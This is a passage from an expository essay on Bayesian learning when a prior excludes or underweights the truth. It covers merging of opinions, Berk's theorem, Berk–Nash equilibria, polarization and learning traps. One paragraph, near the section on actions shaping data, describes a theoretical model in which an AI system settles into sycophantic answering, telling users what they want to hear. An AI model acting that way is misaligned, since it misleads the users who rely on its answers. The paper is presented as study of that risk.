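a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. This never differs from the observed proportion of heads by more than 1/(n + 2), and the observed proportion tends to the true bias.

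The forecasts converge because 0.5 lies in the support of the prior. A hypothesis is in the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability, even if the hypothesis itself has none. The uniform learner starts with a 2% probability that the bias is within 0.01 of one half. If half the tosses land heads, this rises to about 16% after 100 tosses, 47% after 1,000 and 95% after 10,000. The forecasts converge even though the probability that the bias is exactly one half stays at zero.

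Prior weight near the truth helps a learner almost as much as a grain of truth. Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the biases within 0.01 of one half have total weight 1/50, and each loses at most about 0.0002 nats per toss relative to a fair coin. If the coin is fair, the learner's expected total loss after n tosses is therefore at most ln 50 + 0.0002n. A wider neighbourhood has more prior weight but a higher loss per toss, so the best width depends on n. Hutter uses a width proportional to 1/√n, roughly the precision with which n tosses can identify a bias, and finds that the total loss grows only logarithmically. For the uniform learner and a fair coin, it is about 2.7 nats after 1,000 tosses and 6.2 after a million. A learner that gives the exact truth a prior probability of one in a million loses at most 13.8 nats, and the uniform learner would take about four trillion tosses to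 exceed that.

A learner whose prior is uniform over biases below 0.4 also gives the exact value 0.5 probability zero, but here 0.5 is outside the support, because the whole interval within 0.1 of it has probability zero. Each of the learner's forecasts is an average of biases below 0.4, so it stays below 0.4 whatever the data. If the coin is fair, the learner's expected log loss on every toss is at least 0.02 nats higher than if it had forecast 0.5. Such a prior is misspecified, meaning that neither its hypothesis space nor its support contains the truth.

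| Prior over the coin's bias | Probability of exactly 0.5 | Is 0.5 in the support? | Expected loss after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin | After a million tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weight on 0.5, half spread uniformly | 1/2 | Yes | under 0.7 nats | under 0.7 nats |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | Yes | 2.7 nats | 6.2 nats |
| Uniform from 0 to 0.4 | 0 | No | over 20 nats | over 20,000 nats |

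The learner in the last row gives positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses, including a thousand heads in a row. A learner can thus exclude the truth without any observation contradicting its prior outright, and someone could detect the problem only by comparing its accumulated loss with a rival forecaster's.

Permanently wrong probabilities need not lead to worse choices. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a coin lands heads one time in three, but a learner is certain that the chance is one in four. The learner guesses tails every time, just as someone who knew the true chance would, so it loses nothing by its error, though it would lose if it had to set betting odds.

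### Strong and weak merging

The uniform learner's one remaining defect is that, after any number of tosses, it still gives probability zero to the event that the long-run proportion of heads is exactly one half. If the coin is fair, the true probability of this event is one. As QuantEcon points out, the total variation distance between the learner's probabilities for the whole future and the true ones therefore stays at 1 forever, even as the learner's forecast of the next toss becomes accurate.

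The two standards can be far apart, as Laplace's own example of the sunrise shows. Suppose the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, or about 1.8 million times. The rule of succession gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that it will rise tomorrow. After n sunrises, the probability of m more in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The probability that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years is therefore about one half, and the probability that it will rise every day forever is zero. Laplace thought that anyone who understood what regulates days and seasons should be far more confident than his rule implies, since the rule ignores that knowledge.

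*Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, a 1992 working paper by Kalai and Lehrer published in 1994, distinguished the two kinds of agreement. Strong merging, the conclusion of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, requires probabilities to be close for every future event, such as over half of the remaining tosses landing heads (an example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). Weak merging requires this only for events within a fixed number of future observations. The uniform learner merges weakly with every coin, since its forecast for the next toss converges to the coin's true bias.

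If every one-step forecast becomes accurate, forecasts over any fixed horizon do too, so it is enough to check forecasts of the next observation. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, credits this point to Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky. It holds because the probability of a sequence is a product of one-step probabilities. For example, the probability of two heads in a row is the probability of a head times the probability of another head after it.

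The likelihood ratio Zₙ is here the true probability of the first n observations divided by the learner's. Strong merging corresponds to a ratio that converges, and the uniform learner's ratio does not. If half the tosses land heads, Zₙ is about 8 after 100 tosses and 80 after 10,000, and it grows without limit, roughly in proportion to √n. But each new toss multiplies it by a factor closer and closer to 1. Kalai and Lehrer proved that weak merging follows if these factors almost surely tend to 1. They also proved a near converse, that weak merging implies the factors tend to 1 in probability.

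Kalai and Lehrer wanted a theory of how players reach equilibrium in infinitely repeated games, for which weak merging is usually enough. As Noguchi explains, players who discount future payoffs don't need accurate beliefs about the infinite future. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) notes that one-step prediction was also central to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Strong merging matters for questions about whether something will ever happen or will always happen. A learner with a smooth prior may be unable to learn the answer to such a question, even though it forecasts each new case almost perfectly.

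An even weaker standard allows a learner to keep making bad forecasts, as long as they become rare. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, called this almost weak merging and showed that it can hold without absolute continuity, for example if the learner's prior is "diffused around" the truth. Suppose that every toss of a coin lands heads. A learner forecasts heads with certainty except on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it gives heads a probability of one half. It never stops making bad forecasts, so it does not merge weakly with the truth, but it makes only 20 of them in the first million tosses. The terminology varies between papers. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) uses "merging" for weak merging and "weak merging" for almost weak merging.

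No prior achieves even weak merging on every stream. Given any learner, one can construct a stream by always choosing the outcome to which the learner assigns the lower probability, and heads if the two are equal. For the uniform learner, this stream alternates heads and tails forever. It is perfectly predictable and half of it is heads, yet the learner's forecast keeps returning to one half. The learner's prior covers every bias but only independent tosses, so it excludes every pattern in their order. A prior that includes alternation would forecast this stream well, but the same construction would produce another stream that the new learner forecasts badly.

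Noguchi determined exactly when a single prior can merge weakly with every process in a set. His condition uses conditioning rules, which sort all possible histories into finitely many classes. A simple rule, for example, sorts histories by whether the last toss was heads or tails. A process approximately fits a rule if the chances for the next observation are nearly the same after any two histories in the same class. Such a prior exists if and only if there is a countable family of rules such that, for every process in the set and any margin of error, some rule in the family fits the process within that margin from some date on. The set of all coins with independent tosses meets this condition, and so does the set of all Markov processes, in which the next outcome depends on a fixed number of recent ones, but the set of all processes does not.

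Two learners with reasonable-looking priors may therefore still fail to agree, even about the next observation. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) considers two people whose priors over sequences of zeros and ones are drawn at random, under a very permissive definition of "random", and shows that there is no chance they will come to agree on the probability that the next digit is a one. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because scientists and forecasters do not draw their priors at random from everything mathematically possible. It does mean that merging depends on what their priors have in common.

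### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The obvious precaution is to give nothing a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley exempted logical truths and falsehoods. In *Making Decisions*, he recommended assigning a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon being made of green cheese. Someone who assigned it zero would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

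Giving a strange hypothesis a small positive weight barely raises the bound on forecasting loss when another hypothesis is true. A prior weight of one in a million for the strange hypothesis multiplies the weight of every other hypothesis by 0.999999. If one of the others is true, its bound rises by about a millionth of a nat. If the strange hypothesis is true, the learner's total expected loss is at most 13.8 nats, where it would otherwise have had no bound. It is therefore hard to see a good reason to give zero weight to any hypothesis that a learner can state and that makes definite predictions.

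Philosophers have generalized this precaution into a requirement called regularity, which says that every possible event must have positive probability. One argument for it is that a learner that gives a possible event probability zero would regard a bet as fair even if it loses money when the event occurs and pays nothing otherwise. Accepting such a bet is coherent, because the bet is not sure to lose, but it still seems foolish.

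Ordinary probabilities cannot satisfy regularity over uncountably many possibilities. Take the possible biases of a coin, exactly one of which is correct. At most one can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general fewer than n above 1/n. Any positive probability exceeds 1/n for some n, so one can list every bias with positive probability by going through n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, adding finitely many at each step. This list is countable, but there are uncountably many biases, so all but countably many have probability zero.

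The same counting argument shows that no learner can merge strongly with every coin, a result that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits to Daniil Ryabko. If such a learner gives positive probability to every finite sequence of tosses, then by the converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem it must also give positive probability to each exact long-run proportion of heads. A learner can favour any countable collection of biases, such as all the fractions, but it has to leave out the rest.

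Some defenders of regularity, including the philosopher David Lewis, have instead proposed giving up real-valued probabilities and allowing infinitesimal ones, which are positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Each exact bias could then have an infinitesimal probability, and no possibility would have probability zero.

Timothy Williamson argued in *How Probable Is an Infinite Sequence of Heads?* (2007) that infinitesimals do not save regularity. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. All the tosses land heads only if the first does and all the later ones do, so the probability of "all heads" is half that of "all heads from the second toss on". Now suppose a second fair coin is first tossed at the same time as the first coin's second toss, and once a second after that. "All heads" for the second coin should be as probable as "all heads from the second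 toss on" for the first, since both describe the same kind of tosses at the same times. But it should also be as probable as "all heads" for the first coin, because starting a second later makes no difference to a fair coin. The probability of "all heads" must then equal half of itself, so it must be zero, whether or not infinitesimals are available.

Defenders of infinitesimals, among them Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers, can reject one of these equalities. "All heads" for the first coin requires strictly more than "all heads from the second toss on", so under regularity it must have a lower probability, and the starting date does matter. This reply is consistent, but its drawback is that two physically identical sequences of tosses can differ in probability merely because they begin at different times.

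An infinitesimal prior probability does little to help a learner. Suppose the uniform learner gives the exact bias 0.5 an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the evidence has multiplied the odds of that bias by about 80. But any finite multiple of an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal, so no finite amount of data will raise the hypothesis's probability even to one in 10¹⁰⁰. Infinitesimals let a learner call a hypothesis possible, but to recover with a loss of ln(1/w), the learner needs a prior probability w that is an ordinary positive number.

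## Where a learner ends up when its prior excludes the truth

### Berk's theorem

A learner with a misspecified prior updates like any other. Its posterior probabilities add up to one, so as the evidence discredits some of its hypotheses, the rest must gain, even if every hypothesis is false. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed which ones gain.

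Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a learner considers only two possibilities, a 50% coin and a 20% coin. Each head multiplies the odds for the 50% coin by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If 14 of the first 20 tosses land heads, the combined factor is 2.5¹⁴ × 0.625⁶, or about 22,000. A learner that began at even odds is now 99.995% certain that the coin is fair. It will keep forecasting heads with 50% probability, and further tosses will make it more certain.

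The KL divergence from the true coin is again about 0.082 for the 50% coin, and it is about 0.583 for the 20% coin. The log odds in favour of the 50% coin grow by the difference, about 0.5 per toss on average. The prior affects only how long the learner takes to favour the 50% coin. A learner that began at a million to one in favour of the 20% coin would reach even odds after about 28 tosses.

For a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations from one fixed distribution, Berk's theorem is:

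*The total posterior probability of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth tends to 1, almost surely under the true distribution.*

The proof is the argument behind Savage's result, with the closest hypothesis in place of the true one. The closest hypothesis's lead in log-likelihood over any worse hypothesis grows in proportion to the number of observations and eventually outweighs any advantage the prior gave the worse one. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews the version for a continuum of hypotheses. Under mild conditions on the likelihoods, and with a prior density bounded away from zero, the posterior probability of any closed set that excludes the best-fitting hypotheses falls to zero exponentially fast. For example, a learner with a uniform prior over biases up to 0.4 who watches a fair coin will become certain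 that the bias is very close to 0.4.

The hypothesis that is "closest" in the theorem's sense can be numerically farther from the truth than another. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a learner considers only 99% and 70%. The 99% hypothesis is off by 9 percentage points and the 70% hypothesis by 20, but their divergences are about 0.144 and 0.116, so the learner becomes certain of 70%. Tails comes up on one toss in ten, and each time it counts heavily against the 99% hypothesis, which gives it a probability of only 1%. A hypothesis that gives probability zero to something that does happen is infinitely far from the truth by this measure.

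The learner's growing certainty also doesn't show that its hypothesis fits well. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows this with a stream of only one kind of signal. In a coin version of the example, the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 70% and 30%, and every toss lands heads. After 20 tosses, the odds for the 70% coin have grown by a factor of about 23 million, although even that coin produces 20 heads in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. The posterior compares the hypotheses only with one another, so it can approach certainty while the data become less and less probable under all of them.

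### Two hypotheses that fit equally well

The theorem does not determine how the posterior behaves when several hypotheses tie for the smallest divergence. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges, and Esponda and Pouzo present it with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two chances of heads, 25% and 75%.

By symmetry, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. A head multiplies the odds for the 75% coin by three and a tail divides them by three, so a learner that starts at even odds reaches odds of 3^(heads − tails). The log odds follow a symmetric random walk, moving up or down by ln 3 with equal probability. It almost surely returns to its starting point infinitely often and also goes arbitrarily far in both directions. The learner's probability for the 75% coin therefore keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 1 and 0, whatever its prior odds were.

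A learner in this position is nearly always confident in one of its two hypotheses, because the gap between the numbers of heads and tails typically grows like the square root of the number of tosses, and a lead of five gives odds of 243 to 1. The chance that the learner gives one hypothesis a probability above 99% is 62% at the hundredth toss and 96% at the ten-thousandth. At even odds it would give heads the correct probability of 50%, the average of 25% and 75%, but it is rarely near even odds. Its changes of mind also become rarer as the tosses accumulate, so anyone who watched it for a limited time could easily conclude that it had settled.

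A small change in the coin's bias breaks an exact tie. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the log odds for the 75% coin rise by an average of about 0.022 per toss, and the learner eventually becomes certain of 75%.

### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

Whether this matters depends on how far the closest hypothesis is from the truth and on what the learner uses it for. If the KL divergence is small, forecasts of the next observation must be good. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. For a learner that watches a 70% coin and settles on 69%, the bound is 1.1 percentage points, an error that would harm few decisions.

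A learner with a badly wrong model can still get some things right. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended Berk's result to very large hypothesis spaces, such as all smooth curves, and showed how quickly the posterior concentrates. They applied this to regression, the estimation of a curve from noisy measurements. Under suitable conditions, a learner who wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution will still find the right curve. When the model assumes normal errors, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is the one with the smallest average squared error, and the true curve of averages minimizes that error whatever the shape of the noise. This answers part of Savage's worry about taking a normal model literally, but the learner's estimate of how often extreme errors occur can remain far from the truth.

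More generally, the divergence is an average over the data that the learner sees, and common observations dominate an average. Decisions may depend on rare ones. Suppose that half the parts a factory produces are of the heavier of two grades, and that one part in a thousand has a dangerous fault, independently of its grade. A learner considers two hypotheses:

| | Share of heavy parts | Rate of faults | KL divergence per part |
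|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| First hypothesis | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0036 |
| Second hypothesis | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0204 |

The first hypothesis understates the rate of faults a hundredfold, but the learner comes to prefer it because the second is slightly wrong about every part. After 10,000 parts, about ten of them faulty, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by an average of 168 nats, which is overwhelming. Suppose that an inspection costs $5 per part and always catches a fault, which would otherwise cost $50,000. Inspection is worth $50 per part, but the learner values it at 50 cents and stops inspecting. The rejected hypothesis would have led to the right decision. More data of the same kind would only strengthen the learner's preference for the first hypothesis.

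### Consensus or polarization

Two learners who have the same list of false hypotheses usually still come to agree, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. If both consider only the 50% coin and the 20% coin, tosses of a 70% coin will make both certain of 50%, whatever their prior odds.

If their lists differ, shared evidence can drive them apart. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* begins with how easily this can happen in the short run. Suppose two people agree that a coin is fair, but one gives a bill a 10% chance of passing and the other gives it 90%. Consider the claim that either the coin lands heads and the bill passes, or the coin lands tails and the bill fails. Both give this claim a probability of 50%. If the coin then lands heads, their probabilities for the claim become 10% and 90%, though neither has reasoned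 badly. They now disagree about the claim because they already disagreed about the bill, and the vote will settle both disagreements.

Their main result concerns disagreement that no amount of evidence will settle. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes that one learner's measure Q is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, P. Nielsen and Stewart require this only for events that a finite number of observations can settle, so that P can condition on anything that Q might observe. A standard theorem of measure theory, the Lebesgue decomposition, then splits Q into two parts:

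Q = δQₐ + (1 − δ)Qₛ

Qₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, while Qₛ puts all its probability on an event to which P assigns probability zero. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. By Nielsen and Stewart's consensus-or-polarization law, the total variation distance between the two learners' updated probabilities tends to 0 with Q-probability δ and to 1 with Q-probability 1 − δ.

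The law holds because Q can be treated as drawing its stream from Qₐ with probability δ and from Qₛ otherwise. In the first case the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and the learners merge. In the second, Q's probability for some event tends to 1 while P's stays at 0. If δ = 1, the law reduces to the original theorem. It also strengthens the converse, because if the learners fail to merge, the distance between them almost surely goes to its maximum.

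One learner gives 60% probability to a coin being fair and 40% to it landing heads 70% of the time. Another gives 90% to it being fair and 10% to it landing heads 20% of the time. The distance between their opinions starts at 0.4. The first learner gives probability 0.6 to their opinions merging, and the second gives it 0.9. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, and both learners condition correctly on the same 100 tosses with 70 heads, the first becomes 99.96% sure of the 70% rate, the second becomes practically certain that the coin is fair, and the distance between them grows to 0.9996.

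The law rules out any outcome between merging and polarizing, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or fluctuates forever, but only with probability one according to Q. It can fail on a stream that both learners exclude, such as tosses of a fair coin when both consider only coins that land heads 25% or 75% of the time. Suppose one learner starts at even odds and the other gives the 75% coin a probability of 10%. Their measures are mutually absolutely continuous, so both are certain that they will merge. But whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, their posteriors for the 75% coin return to 50% and 10%. With a fair coin this almost surely happens infinitely often, so the learners neither merge nor polarize.

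Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the classic merging results are "something of an artifact" of absolute continuity, which they regard as a strong assumption with little motivation. No rule of rationality determines whose null events a learner should adopt. John Earman suggested that agreement about zero probabilities might help to define a scientific community, but Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would settle by definition whether real communities meet the condition. They also note that two learners can violate absolute continuity while holding very similar opinions, for instance if one gives an event probability zero and the other one in a million.

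That last objection is weaker than it looks, because their own law implies that the consequences are proportionate to the violation. If the one-in-a-million event is the only violation, δ is 0.999999, and the learner who thinks the event possible is still almost certain that the two will merge. The failure is serious when one learner excludes something that the other considers likely, or that is true.

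### An endless series of bets

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use betting to explain why lasting disagreement requires such a violation. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 70% of the time. They agree to bet on every toss. The first pays the second $4 on heads, and the second pays the first $6 on tails. The first expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = $1 per toss, and the second expects to gain 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = $1.

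Both would be willing to repeat the bet forever, and by the law of large numbers each is certain of winning an average of $1 per toss in the long run. Every dollar that one wins the other loses, so each is certain of a long-run average to which the other assigns probability zero, even though both consider either outcome of a single toss possible. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, the first person will have lost about $1,000 after 1,000 tosses and will still expect to gain $1 on the next. The losses provide no new evidence, because they follow from tosses on which this person has already conditioned.

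Miller and Sanchirico turn the example into an alternative proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Suppose that merging fails with positive Q-probability. Then, with positive Q-probability, the two learners disagree infinitely often by more than some fixed ε about the probability of an event, and these events can be chosen so that finitely many observations settle each one. Each time they disagree, they can make a bet that both expect to win by one dollar. They settle each bet before making the next, so the bets are uncorrelated, and no stake needs to exceed 2/ε dollars. A law of large numbers therefore applies. Q gives positive probability to the event that the disagreements continue forever and the learner with prior P loses an average of one dollar per bet, but P gives this event probability zero. So Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

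The proof also shows how strong the assumption of absolute continuity is. Any statistic that converges to a particular value with probability one under P must converge to the same value with probability one under Q, whether it is an average, the frequency of some pattern or the winnings from a betting system. Miller and Sanchirico find this implausibly strict. They point out that the uniform distribution, which seems the least restrictive choice for a finite set of outcomes, is highly restrictive over infinite sequences of tosses, because it gives probability zero to every long-run frequency of heads except one half. That is a fair warning about the uniform measure over sequences, but it applies less to a learner with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, because that prior leaves the long-run frequency open.

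Each person would be right to bet if their own prior were correct, so the bets do not show that either is incoherent. But a broker could exploit the two together by charging each of them 50 cents per bet. The broker would make a guaranteed dollar per toss, and both clients would still expect to come out ahead.

### When actions shape the data

In all these examples, the coin behaves the same way whatever the learner does. But a learner's beliefs often influence its actions, and its actions determine what it observes next, so the hypothesis that fits best may depend on the learner's own behaviour. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extended Berk's theorem to this situation.

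A strategy, which may mix actions at random, is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every action it uses is optimal under some single belief that gives positive probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The divergence for each action is weighted by how often the learner takes it. With several players, each player's strategy must meet these conditions. Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite game that meets their regularity conditions has such an equilibrium, and that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles on one.

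Their example of an instructor, based on a story from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, shows how the two conditions interact. A student gives two performances, which are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nothing the instructor says between them affects the second. The instructor wants a good second performance and can praise or criticize the first. Criticizing an above-average performance, or praising a below-average one, reduces the instructor's reputation by κ times the performance's distance from the average.

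The instructor believes the second performance will equal the first, plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus noise. This model omits regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad performances to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the instructor starts by criticizing the below-average performances and praising the rest, the criticized students will improve by 0.8 on average and the praised students will get worse by 0.8. The best explanation within the instructor's model is that criticism helps and praise harms.

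If κ is 2, an apparent advantage of 1.6 for criticism justifies criticizing anyone whose performance is less than 1.6/2 = 0.8 above average. Under this new policy, the few students who still receive praise have done exceptionally well, so they fall back further, and praise looks even worse. The best cutoff rises to 0.87 and settles at about 0.88. In equilibrium, the instructor criticizes 81% of students and believes that criticism raises performance by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43. Both figures match the average changes the instructor observes. If the loss of reputation is small enough, the instructor criticizes everyone.

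More experience doesn't help the instructor, because every new class of students shows the same pattern. Adding one unknown parameter for how much the second performance depends on the first would help. The instructor would then learn that this dependence is zero and that praise and criticism have no effect.

A learner may also never settle on a single action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average it would sell 34 units at the low price, for revenue of 68, and 2 units at the high price, for revenue of 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but its prior excludes slopes as steep as the true one. While it charges 2, the line that fits best implies that it would sell 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so it expects to earn more by raising the price. Once it has charged 10 for long enough,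 the lines that fit best imply that the low price would earn more. In the only equilibrium, it mixes between the two prices, charging 2 in 35 cases out of 36, and its beliefs about average sales are wrong at both prices.

Other false models still lead to the best choice. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker whose marginal tax rate, the tax on an extra dollar, rises with income. For illustration, let the tax be a quarter of the square of income, let income equal effort plus a small random shock, and let the cost of effort be half its square. The best level of effort is then 2/3. A worker who believes that tax is proportional to income learns the average rate, mistakes it for the marginal rate, which is twice as high, and works too hard, at 0.8. A worker who believes that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant marginal rate is also wrong, but learns the correct marginal rate around the income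 they earn and chooses exactly 2/3. This second model is accurate only near that income. At an income of 2, it implies a tax of about 0.56, while the real tax would be 1.

Two false beliefs can each sustain themselves. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies a learner that uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and taking the action that would be best if it were true. In one case the learner has two false hypotheses, and each best fits the data that its own recommended action produces. The learner ends up certain of one of them at random, with probabilities that the paper calculates. Two such learners with identical priors could therefore end up certain of different hypotheses, because their actions gave them different evidence.

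*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same concept to an AI system that can answer either honestly or sycophantically (telling users what they want to hear). Two numbers, one for each kind of answer, describe the rewards. With a correct model, there is a single equilibrium unless the two numbers are equal. Under the paper's misspecified model, the equilibria depend on whether each number exceeds one half. If both do, honesty and sycophancy are both equilibria. If neither does, there is no equilibrium in which the system always gives one kind of answer, and its behaviour can alternate between the two. This is a theoretical result about a simple model, so whether real systems behave this way is an empirical question.

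### Which misspecifications persist

Most of this work takes the false model as given. In their 2026 review, Esponda and Pouzo describe newer research on which false models survive over time and how people should act if they suspect their own model is wrong. Earlier, Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, characterized the long-run beliefs of groups of learners whose models are wrong in different ways, with applications that include partisan bias and overreaction to news. Their results can show when a varied group can legitimately be replaced by a single representative learner.

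One approach to survival is evolutionary, with models spreading if the people who use them earn high payoffs. The model that earns the most can differ from the one that fits the data best. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines this for strategic settings, where a person's payoff also depends on how others respond.

In strategic settings, a false belief can raise the profit of the firm that holds it. Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both know this, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose one firm is certain that an extra unit of output lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, and estimates the general level of demand from the prices it observes. It produces more, and its rival, which knows the true demand and anticipates this, produces less. In equilibrium the mistaken firm produces 1/2 and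 the rival 1/4. The price is 1/4, exactly as the mistaken firm expects, so nothing it observes contradicts its model. It earns 1/8, more than the 1/9 it would earn with correct beliefs. A monopolist with the same false belief would earn 2/9 instead of 1/4. Selection by profit would therefore remove the error in a monopoly but preserve it in the two-firm market.

The firm's model agrees with everything the firm observes, but Berk–Nash equilibrium does not require this. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) objects that the belief need only be the best available, however badly it fits, and that only the outside analyst considers that the model might be wrong. In the paper's alternative, players take that possibility into account when they choose, and the only hypotheses allowed are those that agree with what the players observe after the actions they actually take.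 The instructor's beliefs would fail this test because they imply that, among students who receive the same response, those who do better the first time will also tend to do better the second time. The instructor's own records show no such relation.

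## Why including the truth may not be enough

If a learner's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the truth positive probability, the learner's forecasts will come to match the true probabilities, but only for observations the learner actually makes. A prior spread over a continuum can include the truth but give it zero probability. A learner can therefore include the truth in either of these ways and still hold a false belief forever.

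### Hypotheses that predict the same observations

Suppose someone tests a smoke alarm every week by pressing its button, and either the whole alarm works or only the smoke sensor is dead. The bell rings in both cases, so each test has a likelihood ratio of 1. If they start with a 10% probability that the sensor is dead, they will still be at 10% after 500 tests. Their prior gives the truth positive probability and they predict every test correctly, but the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about whether the alarm will sound in a fire.

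Even when a prior includes the truth, the data may not distinguish it from other hypotheses. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of someone who hears only the results of a coin's tosses and must work out its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but not the denomination. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, points out that a learner's probability for a non-identifiable hypothesis still converges, but not necessarily to 0 or 1. A Bayesian can foresee this, so non-identifiability involves no overconfidence.

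The problem is harder to notice when the learners are unsure how to interpret their evidence. Suppose two people read an endless series of studies on whether a chemical is harmful. Each study reports "harmful" or "harmless" and is correct with a fixed probability, called its reliability, which neither reader knows. Both readers start with a 50% probability that the chemical is harmful. The first reader gives 99% probability to a reliability between 0.79 and 0.81 and spreads the other 1% evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The second reader does the same, but gives the 99% to a reliability between 0.69 and 0.71.

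If 80% of the studies report "harmful" in the long run, either the chemical is harmful and the reliability is 0.8, or it is harmless and the reliability is 0.2. The first reader's prior density is 4,951 times as high at 0.8 as at 0.2, so this reader ends up 99.98% sure that the chemical is harmful. The second reader's density is the same at both values, so this reader stays at 50%. Both end up expecting the next study to report "harmful" with a probability of 80%. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to their predictions about the reports, but not to their opinions about the chemical. At the outset, each reader is 99% sure that they will never agree about the chemical.

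Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved a general result of this kind in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). Learners who know how their signals relate to the truth will eventually agree, but an arbitrarily small doubt about that relation can prevent agreement. In the example, shrinking the 1% to one in a million would leave the second reader at 50%. Removing it would make the second reader certain that the chemical is harmful, because 80% is much closer to 70% than to 30%.

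The result depends on how each reader's doubt about the source's reliability is distributed. If the second reader's density were a bell curve centered on 0.7, it would be far higher at 0.8 than at 0.2, and the readers would almost agree. Permanent disagreement therefore requires each reader to consider very different reliabilities about equally plausible, which is a questionable assumption for careful studies but a natural one for a source that might be lying. More reports from the same source won't resolve the disagreement, so the readers need a different kind of evidence, such as the source's record on chemicals whose effects they already know.

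### Evidence that the learner chooses

Holding a smoking match under the alarm would settle the question about its sensor. But if the learner chooses its own tests, its current beliefs may give it a reason never to run the one that would correct them.

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. It knows that machine A pays $1 half the time. Machine B pays $1 either 90% of the time or 20% of the time, and the learner thinks there is a 20% chance that the 90% rate is correct. It therefore expects 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34 cents from B and 50 cents from A. If it cares only about the next payment, it chooses A every time and learns nothing about B. If B really pays 90% of the time, the learner earns an average of 40 cents less per round than it would from B, forever, even though it always gives the true rate a probability of 20%.

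A more patient learner would experiment, but this only reduces the problem. Suppose the learner values each payment at 90% of the same payment one round earlier, so all later rounds together count nine times as much as the present one. Trying B once costs an average of 16 cents. B pays with probability 34%, and if it does, its expected payment rises to 57 cents. Before the trial, the chance to stay with B from then on is worth about 22 cents, so the trial is worthwhile.

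But if B is the better machine, the first trial fails one time in ten. After a failure, the learner's probability for the higher rate falls to 3%, and another trial would cost 28 cents. Even if that trial were certain to reveal the truth, the information would be worth only about 11 cents, so the learner never tries B again. A learner that maximizes its expected payments thus has at least a 10% chance of abandoning the better machine for good. This learner can go wrong even with a correct model, whereas the monopolist and the instructor went wrong because their models excluded the truth.

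Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed an extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) using AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it includes the truth if the truth is computable, but it can still be what Leike and Hutter call dogmatic.

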